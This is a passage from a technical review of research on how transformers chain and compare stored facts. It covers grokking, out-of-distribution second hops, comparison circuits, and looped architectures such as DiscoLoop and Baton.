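1. Take the layer-5 state for Clara from the r1 position of a training chain that passes through Clara.
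2. Take the layer-5 state for "teacher" from the r2 position of a training chain that ends with that relation.
3. Feed the two states into layer 6 and train the upper layers to answer "Elif".

They did this for all the OOD facts over several rounds, and included ordinary training in each round to preserve the network's existing abilities. All the states came from chains of ID facts, and the network never trained on a chain containing an OOD fact. The network had already trained for 3.5 million steps. After 7,750 steps of this new training, its accuracy on both IO and OO queries had risen substantially.

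Zhang and colleagues see this as confirmation that the upper layers had struggled to use OOD facts in this form. But both accounts predict the improvement, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. The extra training writes each OOD fact into layers 6 to 8 with the bridge in exactly the form that a chain will deliver, which supplies both the stored fact and the readable input.

The test does rule out the explanation that the network must see an OOD fact in a complete chain before it can use that fact as a second hop. The rise on OO queries also shows that the lower layers can deliver a usable bridge from an OOD fact, at least in a network that has already learned to answer OI queries.

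A better test would give the upper layers the facts in the wrong form. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in a supplementary experiment. After each pass of ordinary training, they also trained layers 5 to 8 on all the atomic facts, feeding those layers token embeddings, the vectors that normally enter the first layer. In a variant, they removed the atomic facts from ordinary training and trained the lower and upper halves on them separately.

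| Training | IO | OO | OI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | near 0% | near 0% | over 80% |
| Ordinary, plus embeddings fed to layers 5 to 8 | near 100% | about 4% | about 6% |
| Atomic facts taught to each half separately | high | 15% | 25% |

Training on chains continued throughout, so the network could adapt its bridge states to resemble embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues believe that it did. The near-perfect IO score therefore may not mean that a copy is enough whatever its form.

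IO and OO queries both end with OOD facts, all of which the upper layers had trained on. They differ only in whether an ID or an OOD fact produced the bridge state, yet accuracy was near 100% for IO and about 4% for OO. A missing copy can't explain that gap. Most likely, the states from OOD facts didn't adapt as those from ID facts did, which would also explain why OI accuracy collapsed. Another possibility is that the first lookup finished too late for OOD facts in this network.

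Venuto and Venuto found something similar when they changed the training data. Training on OOD facts in the second-hop position didn't help unless ID facts appeared in the same format. Their result is harder to interpret because the entity still entered as a token and the network could have stored the fact in its lower layers.

### When the second fact is within reach

The best evidence for the unreadable-input account comes from networks where storage can't be the obstacle. A looped transformer reuses its layers, so a second pass can reach every fact the first pass could. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one that scored only 8.3% on OOD chains, even though the lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 after the first pass. When they mixed the bridge's token embedding into its hidden state, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without retraining.

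This is the clearest separation of form from storage, but it comes from a different dataset. Fu and colleagues' OOD facts formed a separate graph, so the entities in those facts had never been bridges in training, but in the original experiment the upper layers had already used each bridge entity many times.

Networks trained only on single facts show the same mismatch. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, took the hidden state in which a network had computed b and substituted it for b in the query "b, r2". The network had learned the fact needed to answer this query, but after the substitution it failed completely. In training, b had appeared only as an output or as an input, and no example required the two representations to match.

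*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model, which learns both single hops but can't chain them unless its training also includes examples that map each bridge to itself. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offered a related conjecture about why models that learn "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question. It suggested that a transformer represents an entity one way as a subject in its lower layers and another way as a predicted object in its upper layers, and fails to connect the two.

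Pretrained language models can have this problem too. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts, such as a person's changed citizenship, then asked two-hop questions, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time, and before the change they had known 86% to 91% of the second facts, but they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly.

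Shi then replaced the bridge's hidden state in a middle layer with the original model's state from reading the new country's name. In one model, Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The intervention changed no weights, so the second fact must already have been available.

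These questions resemble OI queries, because the new fact comes first and the second fact is well established. When the new fact came second instead, ordinary fine-tuning already gave 81% to 89% accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in the synthetic experiments. But Shi fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each case, so a model could often succeed by repeating the answer it had just learned. When the new fact came first, many of the wrong answers were such repetitions, such as naming the new country when asked for its head of state.

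## Why does comparison work on facts that were never compared in training?

Wang and colleagues found that when their network compares two people's values, its lower layers retrieve both in parallel and its upper layers only compare them. The upper layers therefore never have to look up a stored fact. The lower layers already store every OOD fact, so the network can use the same copy in a comparison.

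### Following one comparison through the circuit

Take the query "age, Maria, Tom", where Maria is 31 and Tom is 45. Its three positions are a (the attribute), e1 and e2 (the two entities). Using the logit lens and causal tracing, as they had for composition, Wang and colleagues found this route:

- At the "age" position, the network prepares the three possible labels, "younger", "contemporary" and "older". The lens can read them in S[7, a].
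- At the "Maria" position, layers 1 to 5 retrieve her age and leave 31 in S[5, e1].
- At the "Tom" position, the same layers retrieve his age and leave 45 in S[5, e2].
- Layers 6 to 8 compare 31 with 45 and pick the matching label. The final state, S[8, e2], gives "younger".

"Age" is the first token, so its position has no access to the two names, and its hidden states are identical in every question about age. S[7, a] can therefore hold the possible answers but no information about which one is right. Only layer 8 can use this state, since it comes after layer 7. This suggests that the network has mostly finished comparing the values before layer 8, and that layer 8, its last layer, turns the result into the right word for the attribute.

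Causal masking prevents the state at "Maria" from depending on "Tom", which comes later, but the state at "Tom" can draw on "Maria" in every layer. Wang and colleagues therefore traced what affects S[5, e2], and found that after grokking it doesn't depend on e1. The network retrieves Tom's age without using Maria's name or age, which is the best evidence that the two lookups are parallel.

Correct answers alone would be weaker evidence that the network compares the two stored values. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that language models' comparisons of real entities often contradict the numerical values the same models predict, even though using those values would give more accurate answers. The models sometimes rely on surface cues instead. Random tokens offer no such cues, but only the internal measurements show that the network gets its answers from the two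 values.

Wang and colleagues don't report separate tracing results for OOD comparisons, but Pengmei and colleagues traced OOD queries in their 12-layer network, which picks the entity with the largest or smallest value. The states that mattered for the answer were mostly in layers 1 to 7. A linear probe couldn't read the answer from the early layers, but its accuracy rose through the middle layers and peaked near the output. Both results fit an early lookup followed by a late comparison, though they don't show exactly where the values are.

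### What changes during training

The three labels are readable at S[7, a] from the start of grokking, but the two values become readable at S[5, e1] and S[5, e2] only gradually. Over the same period, S[5, e1] and S[7, a] come to affect the answer much more strongly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network moves from memorized answers to a general procedure, as it does in composition.

The bridge entity in composition, by contrast, was readable early on, probably because a two-hop query begins the same way as an atomic query. Comparisons begin differently, because Wang and colleagues write atomic facts with the entity first ("Maria, age") and comparisons with the attribute first ("age, Maria, Tom"). Training on single facts therefore doesn't determine the state at "Maria" in a comparison.

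In a comparison query, Tom's name follows another person's name, which never happens in an atomic query. This makes the success on OOD facts more impressive than the success on OI chains, which Ye and colleagues called illusory because it depended on a shared opening. The network learns from ID facts to look up a value in that position, and it can then do the same for people whose ages it has never compared.

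Counting stored items suggests why the network didn't keep a separate store of facts just for comparisons, which would have left out the OOD facts. At φ = 7.2, a memorizing circuit stores 20,000 atomic facts and 129,600 comparisons, or 149,600 items. A generalizing circuit needs the 20,000 atomic facts, a rule covering 400 pairs of values, and 60 labels (three for each attribute), or about 20,500 items. The memorizing circuit therefore stores about 7.3 times as many items, compared with 4.0 times as many for composition at the same φ. A second copy of the ID facts would add as many as 18,000 items to the generalizing circuit with no benefit, because the lower layers can already supply the values.

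### Why one copy is enough

Both tasks end with a late step that combines two results, but the step needs different knowledge in each.

| | Composition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Results available after layer 5 | The bridge and the second relation | Two values |
| Knowledge needed in layers 6 to 8 | A separate random fact for each bridge and relation | The order of 20 values |
| Size of that knowledge | Up to 38,000 ID facts | 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs |
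| Coverage in training | Only facts that came second in a training chain | Practically every pair, about 324 times each on average |
| Does an OOD fact need a copy in the upper layers? | Yes, to come second | No |

The late step in comparison doesn't depend on whose values are being compared. Once the network has retrieved the ages 31 and 45, it can use what it learned from comparing those two values many times for other people. Even if it had to learn the order separately for each of the 20 attributes, each pair of values would appear about 16 times per attribute on average.

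Comparison also makes it easier to retrieve OOD facts in a form that the upper layers can use. In composition, about 19 ID facts lead to each bridge entity, so the network sees few examples of the state that should represent it. In comparison, 18,000 ID facts share only 20 values, or about 900 facts per value. With so many examples, an OOD fact is more likely to produce a state that resembles the others for the same value. Nobody appears to have measured this resemblance for comparison.

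Measuring how many facts a network can store would be another useful test. Johnston and colleagues found that networks trained on two-hop questions used about as much capacity as storing each fact twice would require. If comparison needs only one copy of each fact, a network trained on comparisons should fit nearly twice as many facts into the same number of weights.

### When parallel lookups are not enough

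Pengmei and colleagues also trained their 12-layer network to sort entities by an attribute. Here too, the network can look up all the values in parallel, but it scored only 18% on lists of three OOD entities and 4% on lists of four when it had to answer directly. The same design scored 91% when it only had to pick the largest or smallest of three.

The difficulty seems to lie in sorting the values, and probably not in looking them up. Pengmei and colleagues trained a network to write out the values before sorting them. For lists of three, it got 99% of the values right but scored 92% on the final answer.

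The number of possible value combinations may be part of the reason. The sorting task has about 100 values, which form roughly a million ordered triples, but the training set at φ = 12.6 has only 252,000 questions. The three-way comparison task has about 20 values and at most about 8,000 ordered triples, so each appears around 30 times in training. The two tasks also differ in how much the network has to output, so the cause isn't certain.

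Comparing a chained attribute should bring back the second-hop problem. Suppose the network must determine whether Maria's spouse, Hugo, is younger than Tom's spouse. The lower layers could find both spouses in parallel, leaving only the upper layers to look up their ages. The upper layers would contain Hugo's age only if some training question had required finding it through another person. Otherwise, the network should do no better than a good guess on questions that depend on Hugo's age, even if it had compared him directly with other people in training. This is an inference from the two circuits, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

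### A harder task with hidden values

So far, the training data has included every value, even the OOD ones. Wang and colleagues built a harder version of the task that leaves all 2,000 OOD values out of training. The network can learn about them only from comparisons with entities whose values are in the training data.

The training data contain about 563,000 facts:

- 18,000 ID atomic facts, which state a value
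- 437,000 comparisons between two ID entities
- 108,000 comparisons between an ID entity and an OOD entity

Each comparison in the last group involves exactly one hidden value, so there are 108,000 ÷ 2,000 = 54 comparisons per hidden value on average. The 108,000 comparisons are about 3% of those possible between ID and OOD entities.

The test asks about two OOD entities, such as Nora and Felix, whose ages never appear in training. Suppose that, in the training data, Nora is younger than Maria, who is 31, and Felix is older than Tom, who is 45. Then Nora must be younger than Felix. Every test question requires a link like this through two ID entities, here Maria and Tom. To answer by searching the facts, a model would have to find a suitable pair among all the comparisons that mention Nora or Felix, and the question doesn't indicate that Maria and Tom are the pair to use.

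The grokked network answered 99.3% of the questions correctly. Wang and colleagues balanced the test across the three labels, so guessing would score 33.3%.

### How the comparisons reveal a value

The network doesn't need to search for a link if it has already worked out Nora's age. Suppose ages are whole years and training includes these comparisons:

| Training comparison | Nora's possible ages |
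|---|---|
| Younger than Maria (31) | 30 or below |
| Older than Ines (25) | 26 to 30 |
| Younger than Paul (29) | 26 to 28 |
| Older than Omar (26) | 27 or 28 |
| Same age as Lena (27) | 27 |

The last comparison would have been enough by itself. With 20 equally likely values, each comparison has a 5% chance of being "equal". The chance that an entity with 54 comparisons has at least one such result is

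1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 94%

The comparisons can still determine most of the other 6% exactly. If they show that an entity is above the value one step below its true value and below the value one step above it, only the true value is left. Including these cases, the comparisons should determine about 99% of the hidden values. These figures are estimates from the design of the dataset and don't measure what the network learned.

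Wang and colleagues measured that directly by prompting the network for the hidden values in the same format as an atomic fact, such as "Nora, age". The network had never trained on the answers, but during grokking it gradually learned to give the right values for most OOD entities. It also formed the same comparison circuit as in the easier task. So it seems to combine the 54 comparisons during training, and when it gets a question, it only has to look up two values and compare them.

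The circuit lets ordinary training find those values. The upper layers can answer questions about Nora correctly only if they receive a suitable value from her position. If the network represented her age as 29, it would get the comparisons with Paul and Lena wrong, and training would push the value towards 27, which fits all of them. Once the network has stored that value, it can make the comparisons without memorizing each one. By the fact count, a memorizing circuit stores 563,000 items here, while a generalizing circuit still stores only about 20,500, so the generalizing circuit's advantage grows to about 27 to 1.

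### Learning an order without any stated values

In the harder task, training stated 90% of the values, which helped the network a lot. Smaller experiments show that a transformer can recover an order even when training states no values. For example, in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested it on pairs that were further apart.

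The network fitted the training comparisons almost immediately. Later, the items' vectors began to line up by rank, and accuracy on distant pairs rose at the same time. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on this line and its true rank reached 0.96.

Singh explains the line by asking which solution weight decay would prefer. Suppose the network compares items by a score sᵢ, which is the position of item i's vector hᵢ along one fixed direction. To get every neighbouring pair right by a margin γ, the scores must satisfy

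sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Weight decay favours the smallest total Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖². Any part of a vector that points away from the line adds to this total without helping with a comparison, so the best solution puts every item on the line. For N items numbered from 0, the smallest total comes from equal gaps around zero:

sᵢ = γ · (i − (N − 1)/2)

The scores then also give the right answer for distant pairs, because the gaps add up. The line never formed in runs without weight decay, as expected under this account.

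However, accuracy on distant pairs fell again with further training, and Singh took the main measurements when that accuracy was highest. The theory describes only the best solution under simplified assumptions, so it can't explain this decline. The experiment shows that training on local comparisons can produce a global order, but not that the order is stable.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) uses the term "geometric memory" for weights that hold global structure absent from the individual training examples. Nora's age fits this description, since no single example reveals it unless the answer happens to be "equal".

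### The 2024 contest with language models

Wang and colleagues compared their grokked network with GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time. They translated the facts about each attribute into simple English sentences and put them in the prompt, with an average of about 28,000 facts per prompt. This was too much text for GPT-4-Turbo. They also gave both models a shorter prompt containing about 5,400 retrieved facts connected to the two people in the question, which were enough to work out the answer.

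GPT-4-Turbo scored 33.3% when it answered directly and 31.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. Gemini's scores ranged from 11.3% to 37.3%, and were much lower when it wrote out its reasoning. When Gemini had all the facts in the prompt and wrote out its reasoning, 70.7% of its answers were that the question couldn't be decided, which counted as wrong.

All of these scores, including the network's 99.3%, are consistent with a test of 150 questions. If the test had 150 questions, the grokked network missed one, and Gemini's best score was too close to the 33.3% expected from guessing to tell the two apart.

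These results are only of historical interest, because much stronger models have long since replaced both. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the task with a later reasoning model or an agent that can write code.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) contains the closest later test. Its system stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment, where the model writes code to examine the text and can call a language model on pieces of it. One of the paper's benchmarks, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 questions that each require checking nearly all pairs of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens. Each answer is a list, and the F1 score measures its accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100.

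| How GPT-5 worked on the text | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Reading it directly | 0.1 |
| Through code, without calls to other models | 43.9 |
| Through code, with one level of calls | 58.0 |
| Through code, with up to three levels of calls | 76.0 |

The large gain came from a better way of working with the text in the prompt, without any training on its contents. So a model that scores poorly when it reads a long list of facts may still be able to reason over facts outside its weights.

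The 2024 task should be easier to solve with code than OOLONG-Pairs because every sentence follows one of a few fixed templates. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model first has to judge what kind of question each entry contains. For the 2024 task, a short program could read the sentences, track the lowest and highest possible age for each person, and compare the results. A current model with access to code would very likely solve it this way, though no published test has confirmed this.

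### Why the contest doesn't favour stored memory in general

The grokked network trained on the facts for many passes and learned to answer exactly this kind of question, while the language models saw the facts once, in a prompt, with no training on the task. The difference in scores therefore reflects training as well as where the facts were stored.

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated some of these factors by training small transformers on orders of seven items. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network could store it in its weights. After learning from neighbouring pairs, it compared distant pairs with above-chance accuracy. When each prompt gave a new order and the training questions covered only neighbours, the network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and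 copy its answer rather than infer the rest of the order.

But networks that read the order from the prompt succeeded on distant pairs if their training had included questions about such pairs. They also succeeded if they were first trained on linear regression, which encourages a network to place items on a line. A network can therefore learn to reason over an order in its prompt, but training has to encourage this more than when the order is stored in its weights.

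The best method also depends on how often the facts change. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two strategies for comparing items. A model can learn the items' ranks in advance and compare them in a single step, but this works only for familiar items. It can instead go through the relations in the prompt one by one, which works for new items but takes more steps when more relations separate the two being compared.

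They tested this trade-off by training transformers on 100 different orders of the same items. When a few orders made up most of the training data, the networks did well on familiar orders and poorly on new ones given in the prompt. When all the orders were about equally common, the reverse was true. Over a broad range in between, the same network did well on both.

The second strategy had drawbacks in larger language models too. When the prompt gave a new order, 18 of 19 models needed more written reasoning for items that were further apart, and more than they needed for familiar facts such as the populations of countries. In Qwen3-32B, removing the direction that encodes a familiar order reduced accuracy on direct questions about that order, but didn't impair the model's step-by-step reasoning over the prompt. Disabling the attention heads that read the relations in the prompt had roughly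 the opposite effect. The two strategies therefore seem to rely on largely separate parts of the model.

The 2024 task suits the first strategy almost perfectly. Its values never change, it has many comparisons for each hidden value, and every test question uses the same values. If Nora's age changed or a new person joined the dataset, a model that reads its facts from a prompt would need only a few sentences of the prompt edited, while the grokked network would need more training. Wang and colleagues regard the two kinds of memory as largely complementary. Weights can compress and combine facts, but they lose detail and can produce false statements, whereas an external text keeps the exact facts and lets a reader check where an answer came from.

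## Does reusing the same layers repair the second hop?

An ordinary transformer fails when the second fact in a chain is OOD, because its upper layers do the second lookup and never learned that fact. A looped transformer runs the same layers again, so the second lookup can use the same stored facts as the first. Looped networks learn to chain OOD facts in several experiments, but how well they do so depends on the training data and on the form in which the bridge reaches the second pass.

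### One block, applied repeatedly

Let f be a block of L layers and h⁽⁰⁾ the token vectors that enter it. Kohli and colleagues write the loop as

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, …, R − 1

The block runs R times with the same weights, and each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input. The network computes its answer from h⁽ᴿ⁾, the output of the final pass. With R = 1, this is an ordinary transformer. A 4-layer block applied twice does as much computation as an ordinary 8-layer network but has half as many layer weights.

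For example, in the OO query "Clara, teacher, landlord", Clara's teacher is Elif and Elif's landlord is Boris. In the first pass, the block can find Elif at the "teacher" position. In the second pass, a state for Elif comes directly before the "landlord" position, much as the token "Elif" does in the atomic query "Elif, landlord". The weights that answer the atomic query run again, so the network doesn't need a second copy of the fact.

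Sharing weights also reduces how much a generalizing circuit has to store. At φ = 7.2, it stores only the 40,000 atomic facts instead of up to 78,000 items, while a memorizing circuit still stores 313,600. The memorizing circuit stores 7.8 times as many items as the generalizing one, up from 4.0 times without sharing. Since one copy of an OOD fact can serve both hops, chaining that fact requires no extra weight.

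This removes the storage problem, but the second pass still receives a hidden state for Elif instead of the token "Elif".

### Success comes late

Wang and colleagues report a test of weight sharing in an appendix to their 2024 study. They gave the last four layers of their 8-layer network the same weights as the first four and trained it at φ = 12.6. OOD accuracy rose from zero, but much more slowly than ID accuracy. They plot the curve but don't state the final accuracy.

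Kohli and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly on a dataset of the original size, with φ at 7.2. They applied a 4-layer block 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. Reusing the same weights many times can make training unstable, so they initialized part of each layer to zero, which made a pass leave its input unchanged at first.

With one pass through its layers, the model failed completely on out-of-distribution (OOD) chains. It succeeded with two passes after about 7,000 epochs (full runs through the training data) and with four after about 2,000. Training with four passes also took fewer hours, even though each step required more computation.

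At about 613 steps per epoch, 7,000 epochs is 4.3 million steps, more than twice the longest run in the 2024 study. So a flat OOD curve over 2 million steps is weaker evidence of permanent failure than it seemed. But Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network still failed on OOD chains after about 45,000 epochs.

The network with four passes learned in three stages. It first memorized its training data, then learned to answer unseen ID chains, and learned to answer OOD chains only when its ID accuracy was nearly perfect. The logit lens showed a similar progression in the network with two passes. At first, that network produced answers without a reliably readable bridge. Then the bridge became readable and correct ID answers followed in later layers, with OOD answers coming last in training.

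Kohli and colleagues also restored hidden states after corrupting the first hop, to see which states would recover the right answer. In the looped network, restoring the state at r1 after any layer of the first pass had an effect. In the ordinary network, the bridge became readable only from about layer 7 for OOD queries, compared with layer 5 for ID queries. The team suggests that the first lookup finishes too late for the second to follow. That can't be the whole explanation, because IO queries also fail, even though they begin with an ID fact.

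### All four types of query

Zhang and colleagues tested shared weights on each type of two-hop query, again tying the top four layers of an 8-layer network to the bottom four. They also tried a Llama-style network, a more recent design than GPT-2, and a natural-language dataset of real facts about people from Wikidata. The dataset had 14,995 entities and a φ of 7.2.

| Network and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
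|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

This is a large improvement over ordinary networks, which score near zero on IO and OO queries, but it is uneven. An appendix to the same study gives lower figures for weight sharing, about 80% on OI and 60% on OO.

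If the two hops failed independently, OO accuracy would be about the product of OI and IO accuracy, which is 94% for the first network and 82% for the second. The actual scores were lower, at 84% and 54%. Both networks also scored below the product on real facts. One plausible reason is that an OOD first hop produces a slightly unusual bridge state, which is good enough to retrieve a well-practised ID fact but not an OOD fact that the network has only looked up from a token.

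Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge state at r1 after layer 5 with the state that the bridge's own token produces after layer 1. They chose these layers because they have the same weights in the model with weight sharing. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 with shared weights and −0.003 without them, so sharing weights pushes the network towards a common format for the two states, though they still don't match perfectly.

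Depth also affected generalization. In a 4-layer network whose top two layers shared weights with the bottom two, training was unstable and OO accuracy reached only about 10%. Networks with 16 and 24 layers generalized faster and did better on IO and OO queries.

### When the second pass can't use the bridge

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the plain looped network that scored only 8.3% on OOD chains had a harder task. Its OOD facts were in a separate graph with 500 entities, as many as the ID graph, and training included only two chains per ID fact. Even on unseen ID chains, the network reached only 71.1% after 3,000 epochs.

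The network's predictions after the first pass were correct for every atomic query but for only 8.8% of the training chains. After the second pass, they were correct for all the training chains, so most of those chains depended on the second pass.

The lens could decode the bridge almost perfectly after the first pass, but the cosine similarity between the bridge's state and its token embedding was only 0.33 for ID queries and 0.27 for OOD queries. The lens can rank "Elif" first by a wide margin even when the state is not closely aligned with the embedding of "Elif", because the ranking depends only on how "Elif" scores relative to other tokens.

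The correction that raised OOD accuracy to nearly 100% was a weighted average of the state and the embedding:

new state = (1 − α) · state + α · normalized embedding of the top-ranked token

Even α = 0.1 raised OOD accuracy to 25.9%. The full gain came at about 0.5, where ID accuracy also approached 100%.

The second pass's need for a cleaner input helps to explain why the plain loop did so much better in other experiments:

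| Study | Training chains per ID fact | Where the OOD facts are | Plain loop on OO chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | same graph, 5% of facts | rises slowly |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | same graph, 5% of facts | succeeds after 2,000 to 7,000 epochs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7.2 | same graph, 5% of facts | 84% (GPT-style) |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | separate graph, half of all facts | 8.3% |
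| Zhang and Chen | 2 | separate graph, half of all facts | at most 1.2% |

In the first three studies, but not the others, the entities in OOD facts also serve as bridges in training, which pushes their hidden states into a usable form. The two groups of studies also differ in the number of chains per fact, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. Zhang and Chen emphasize the number of chains, but when they doubled it to four per fact in the separate-graph task, the plain loop still failed.

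### DiscoLoop

Fu and colleagues built the correction into a new architecture, DiscoLoop, which carries both a hidden state and a token embedding from one pass to the next. For each position's state h, it does the following between passes:

1. It converts h into a probability p_v for every token v, as the output layer would.
2. It averages the token embeddings W_v, weighted by those probabilities: Φ(h) = Σ_v p_v W_v.
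3. It rescales this average and adds it to the state: h + α · norm(Φ(h)).

If h gives "Elif" a probability near 1, Φ(h) is almost exactly the embedding of "Elif". The next pass receives that embedding along with the rest of the state. Every step is differentiable, so the network can adapt to the added signal during training. The strength α is either fixed or set by a small learned gate at each position.

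On the separate-graph task, DiscoLoop came close to 100% on both ID and OOD chains, passing 80% on both at around epoch 500. An ordinary network with the same amount of computation stayed below 20% on ID chains and near zero on OOD chains.

The predictions after the first pass clearly show the shift away from memorization. Early in training, DiscoLoop answered its training chains correctly after one pass, so it must have memorized them. Its first-pass accuracy on those chains then fell sharply towards zero just as test accuracy jumped. The plain loop changed in the same way, but more slowly and less completely.

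DiscoLoop also scored around 95% on OOD chains written as simple English sentences. Fu and colleagues then trained three language models with 440 million weights each on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the plain loop. The gain is small, and the benchmarks don't isolate the chaining of stored facts.

### Does the repair survive ordinary language-model training?

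Zhang and Chen could not get DiscoLoop to work in their own sentence format, which closely resembles one that Fu and colleagues used. Its OOD accuracy never exceeded 1.2%, whether the training loss covered only the answer or every token.

They attribute DiscoLoop's failure on sentences to the feedback at the answer position. DiscoLoop gives every position its own first-pass prediction, so the second pass can copy a first-pass answer instead of looking anything up. A version without that feedback scored 97% and 100% in two runs on the symbolic task. But Fu and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy on that task with the feedback, so these results don't establish why DiscoLoop failed on sentences.

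Zhang and Chen's own design, Baton, puts the decoded embedding in a separate slot that only later positions can read. With training on the answer alone, two of its three variants answered nearly all OOD questions. To test directly whether the bridge's form matters, Zhang and Chen trained one of these two variants again with the bridge's hidden state in the slot instead of the decoded embedding, rescaled to the usual size of an embedding. OOD accuracy fell from 99% to 2%, although the first pass still identified the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. They had predicted this failure. This result is the best evidence that a looped network can have the fact, find the bridge and still fail because of the bridge's form.

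When trained on every token, as language models are, the same variant reached an average peak of 78% on OOD questions and then fell to 49%. It still recalled every atomic fact, and the first pass still found most bridges. Writing the correct embedding into the slot raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss was in the second hop. Zhang and Chen traced part of the cause to the training targets inside two-hop sentences, such as the next relation, but the mechanism remains unknown.

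Looped models trained on ordinary text do benefit from later passes when the facts are in the prompt. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) tested two Ouro models, which run their whole stack of layers four times. The prompts listed who had which box and what colour each box contained, then asked for the colour in one person's box. Accuracy rose from 58% after the first pass to 94% after the third in the smaller model, and from 65% to 99.5% in the larger one. On questions that needed only one fact, accuracy was nearly perfect after the first pass.

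Mu and Wang then copied the attention queries (the vectors that help determine which tokens a position attends to) from the third pass into the first, at the final position. This corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the first pass got wrong and the third got right. Queries copied from a different question corrected 24% and 21%. On natural questions, the effect was smaller and appeared only in the larger model. Because the prompt supplied the facts, the experiment tests how later passes redirect attention but not whether they can retrieve facts stored in the weights.

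### Did the network learn a rule?

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* questions whether success on OOD chains shows that a network has learned a general rule. It reports three experiments on weight-sharing networks, all at φ = 18.

In the first experiment, the network trained on the usual data fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. It took another 200,000 steps to consistently produce the right bridge for OOD queries, and about a million in total to answer them reliably. The researchers then added chains that paired each OOD fact in the test with an ID fact, once in first place and once in second, but never added a chain of two OOD facts. With these chains, the network succeeded within 300,000 steps, and the logit lens showed the same path through the bridge. The study concludes that grokking gradually connects poorly practised facts to a path that already exists for ID facts.

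That is a good argument against treating grokking as the sudden discovery of a new way to reason. But the two kinds of training still aren't equal evidence of systematic generalization. Once every OOD fact has appeared in both positions in the added chains, those facts are no longer OOD. Only the slow run showed a network chaining facts that it had never used in any inference.

In the second experiment, the researchers added only the chains whose second fact was OOD. The resulting network was the one that generalized late without a readable bridge. Later tests with new facts suggest that it worked differently, and that the lens hadn't just failed to detect a bridge.

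Those tests are the fairest comparison because the new facts were unfamiliar to every network. The researchers fine-tuned each network on 2,000 new atomic facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the chains among those old facts. Networks with a readable bridge, whether slow or fast to train, could use a new fact as the first in a chain almost at once. If such a network learned that Anna's mentor is Boris, it could soon name the landlord of Anna's mentor.

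The network couldn't use a new fact as the second in a chain without either another long period of training or many more chains that included the new facts. For example, if it learned that Boris's mentor is Clara, it could still find Boris as Anna's teacher but couldn't name Anna's teacher's mentor. The network without a readable bridge memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones in either position.

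So the looped network had learned a procedure, but it couldn't immediately apply that procedure to every fact it learned. A person who understands "the mentor of Anna's teacher" needs no practice with each new mentor. But when the network learns from the token "Boris" that Boris's mentor is Clara, it can't immediately retrieve that fact from a hidden state for Boris, even though the same weights process both. This resembles the mismatch that Fu and colleagues corrected by adding an embedding, but *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* didn't try that correction. Its results also come from a single high value of φ and only a few ways of adding chains.

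### Longer chains

Models need much more training data to learn chains of three or four facts than chains of two, even when every fact is ID. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), small GPT-2 models learned two-hop questions about 500 entities and 20 relations from 20,000 training questions. To exceed 80% accuracy, they needed 10 times as many questions for three hops and 100 times as many for four. On a smaller dataset, the factors were 5 and 20.

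The need for more data seems to come from the number of relation combinations. Each starting entity has 20² = 400 two-hop questions but 20⁴ = 160,000 four-hop questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, four-hop questions needed no more data than two-hop ones. Without that restriction, the required data grew more slowly than the number of possible questions, falling from 25% of all three-hop questions to 12.5% of all four-hop questions.

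A curriculum that began with two-hop questions and then added longer chains cut the four-hop requirement from 100 times the two-hop amount to 5 times. Mixing all lengths from the start helped only a little.

These ordinary networks retrieved the bridges one after another in successive layers, so longer chains needed more depth. Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers for k hops, assuming that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity:

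L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to k for some sets of relations. It has no practical force at these sizes. With 16-bit numbers and GPT-2's width and heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million.

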